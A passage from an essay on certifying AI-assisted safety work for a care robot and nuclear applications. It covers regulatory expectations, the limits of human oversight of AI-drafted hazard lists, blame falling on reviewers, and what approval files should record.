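Many engineers would object that a qualified engineer who has verified the output and signed it has already done what certification requires, so none of this is necessary. Assessors judge the analysis, which the engineer answers for, and have never investigated whether the engineer got an idea from a textbook, a colleague or an old hazard table. Qualifying the workflow would also add paperwork to a process that Fingleton and Haddon-Cave already found bloated, and the company might have to repeat the qualification whenever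 a better model came out.

EASA's position partly supports this objection. The agency says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify the output. If an organisation relies on the output without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

The condition is easy to meet for the force limit, because the engineer can measure it, but very hard to meet for a list of hazards. Nobody can fully verify that the list is complete by reading it, and an engineer who started from the AI's list hasn't searched independently. A signature therefore isn't enough for the hazard list, and the company should be able to show how its people looked for missing hazards. Verified output is enough for reformatting, cross-references and other work that someone can check line by line.

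One weakness of workflow qualification is that an assessor can't watch the engineers work. Someone could consult a chatbot on their phone before writing the "unaided" list, and the dated file would look the same. Siddique also doesn't provide a tested procedure for qualifying a workflow. For now, a company can only describe its workflow, test it with planted errors and known hazards, and repeat the test when the people, schedule or software change substantially.

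### What nuclear regulators expect

American and British nuclear rules hold the applicant responsible, whatever software it used. US regulations require an applicant to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. In its trial, the AI system Gordian confused a safety limit with an operating range. If a company submitted a chapter containing such an error, it would have to answer to the commission for it, even if the supplier had given assurances about the software.

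In Britain, ONR's principle FP.4 has a similar effect, because an organisation can't show that it understands its hazards just by buying a well-written document from an AI company. British site licences also require suitably qualified and experienced people to carry out duties that may affect safety.

These duties predate language models and don't specify how much checking an AI draft needs. In 2024 the two regulators and their Canadian counterpart published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which mainly covers AI that performs a function in a nuclear application, such as helping to run a cooling system. Using AI to draft the safety case for that system raises different questions.

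The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI, which runs from 2023 to 2027, covers the agency's readiness to regulate AI, staff training and possible uses of AI in its own work. Stein welcomes the plan but points out that the established American and international guidance on human factors is aimed at applicants and plant operators. Regulators can use it to judge how other organisations combine people and automation, and Stein wants them to apply the same discipline to their own use of AI.

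Under the commission's guide NUREG-0711, an applicant has to justify which tasks it automates, work out what its operators must then monitor, and show that they can take over if the automation fails. If a regulator followed the same guide when using AI to screen a 500-page safety case for missing evidence, it would have to explain why this task suits AI, what its reviewers must still read, and how they would do the screening if the software were unavailable or wrong.

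Stein also recommends that reviewers know their AI's limits as well as they know those of a safety-analysis code, and that this knowledge become part of their formal qualifications. The software should display its assumptions prominently and show when a result is close to a limit. For example, "the lifting test meets the requirement" is much more informative to a reviewer when followed by "assuming that the mannequin represents a frightened person".

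If a regulator uses the same model as the applicant, a hazard the model missed when drafting the table may be missed again when it screens the table. The applicant and the regulator would then appear to have checked each other's work, even though both had missed the same hazard. An assessor should therefore know which model the applicant used, and have a person search for serious hazards without seeing either model's list.

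### When the last person to sign takes the blame

Stein recommends naming one person for each judgement, so that nobody can assume a colleague has checked it. But recording a name can also make it easy to blame the wrong person.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even though they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, operators made serious mistakes, but an indicator light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

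Safety certification could produce the same pattern. Suppose a manager gives an engineer 1,000 AI-written entries and two working days to approve them, which is less than a minute for each. An owner later falls because of a wrong entry. The file correctly names the engineer as the person who approved it, but the manager had made a proper check impossible. If the file doesn't also show who set the deadline, an investigator may never discover the manager's role.

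In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also found that the policies give a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will review its decisions, and can blame the official when the review fails. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

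Green wrote about government algorithms that may affect people's benefits or prison sentences, not about safety cases. But the argument applies whenever a company defends an AI-written hazard table by saying that an engineer reviews every row. That statement describes a procedure, and a regulator who accepts it without asking how many errors the engineers find is in the position Green warns about.

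Imperfect oversight is better than none if everything else stays the same. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the errors leaves fewer in the file than no reviewer would. But other things often change. If a regulator accepts a weaker AI or a shorter schedule because human review was promised, the result may be worse than if no review had been promised.

Another reply is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. The legal scholar Johann Laux takes this approach in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with measures such as collective decisions, transparency and accountability for the overseers. Certification already has some of these safeguards, because an outside body examines the company's work and can refuse approval. But the 737 MAX case shows that such a body can fail too, so a company must still test its own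 reviewers.

These replies make a good case for keeping human review, and they are compatible with Green's demand for evidence that it works. Naming a person is still worthwhile if that person has enough time, access to the sources, the skill to judge them and the power to say no. That power is easy to grant on paper. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while organisations penalise the person who does. The care robot's company could look at what happened to the last engineer who delayed a release. If that engineer has had no interesting projects since, colleagues have probably concluded that delaying a release would hurt their own careers.

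### What the approval file should record

An approval file records how the company reached its decision. It needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct who did what, which is difficult if AI-written and human-written text look alike.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) shows the problem with an engineering record that contains results without reasons. Ji gave the AI model Claude a sample requirement from the specification of SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems. It required a vehicle to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 10 metres on a poor road. Claude correctly pointed out that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. But the record didn't include where the 10 metres came from, or whether the figure was a target or a tested result. Claude had to fill these gaps from its training. A different tool could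 have filled them differently, and nobody could have used the record to settle which was right.

Ji wants records to show the source and status of each claim, to distinguish AI contributions from human ones, and to have explicit rules for when a person has verified something. This is a proposal based on one small example, but it costs little to follow. For the care robot's lifting function, the file could contain these entries:

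| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of work | The engineer and the carer saved their hazard list on 3 March, and the AI made its own on 5 March |
| Software | The model, its version and settings, the instructions, and the documents it received |
| Origin and status of each claim | "Wait two seconds before releasing": suggested by the AI, a design target, not yet tested with people |
| What a person checked | The engineer opened the lifting test report and confirmed on page 12 that it used the new gripper |
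| Disagreements | The AI rated an arm movement "low" and the engineer "critical". A carer who knows the setting chose "critical" |
| Evidence that review works | Reviewers found 14 of 20 planted errors in the last exercise, but only one of four deleted rows |
| Time allowed | 24 hours for the hazard search, approved by the head of development |
| Decision | The director approved fetching and calling for help, and refused lifts for people who are alone |

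Recording who set the schedule protects the engineer from being blamed for problems outside their control. Recorded disagreements between the reviewer and the AI are useful because a file with none in 1,000 entries suggests that either the AI was exceptionally good or the reviewer simply agreed with everything. If the director has written a Personal Understanding Statement, it belongs with the decision. Links between claims and sources let reviewers check single rows. Stein notes that they can also reveal a common cause of errors, for example when twelve claims all depend on one report that the AI misread.

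Software can fill in much of this, including dates, versions and the origin of each entry. People have to write the reasons, but they only need to give full reasons for hazards that could kill or badly injure someone and for any claim on which the decision depends.

Such a file can become a formality, and an AI could write convincing reasons for it. An assessor can check for this quickly by choosing three important rows and talking to the people named beside them. The engineer who approved the two-second wait should be able to explain, without opening the file, why the wait isn't one second and what would happen if the owner were still holding on.
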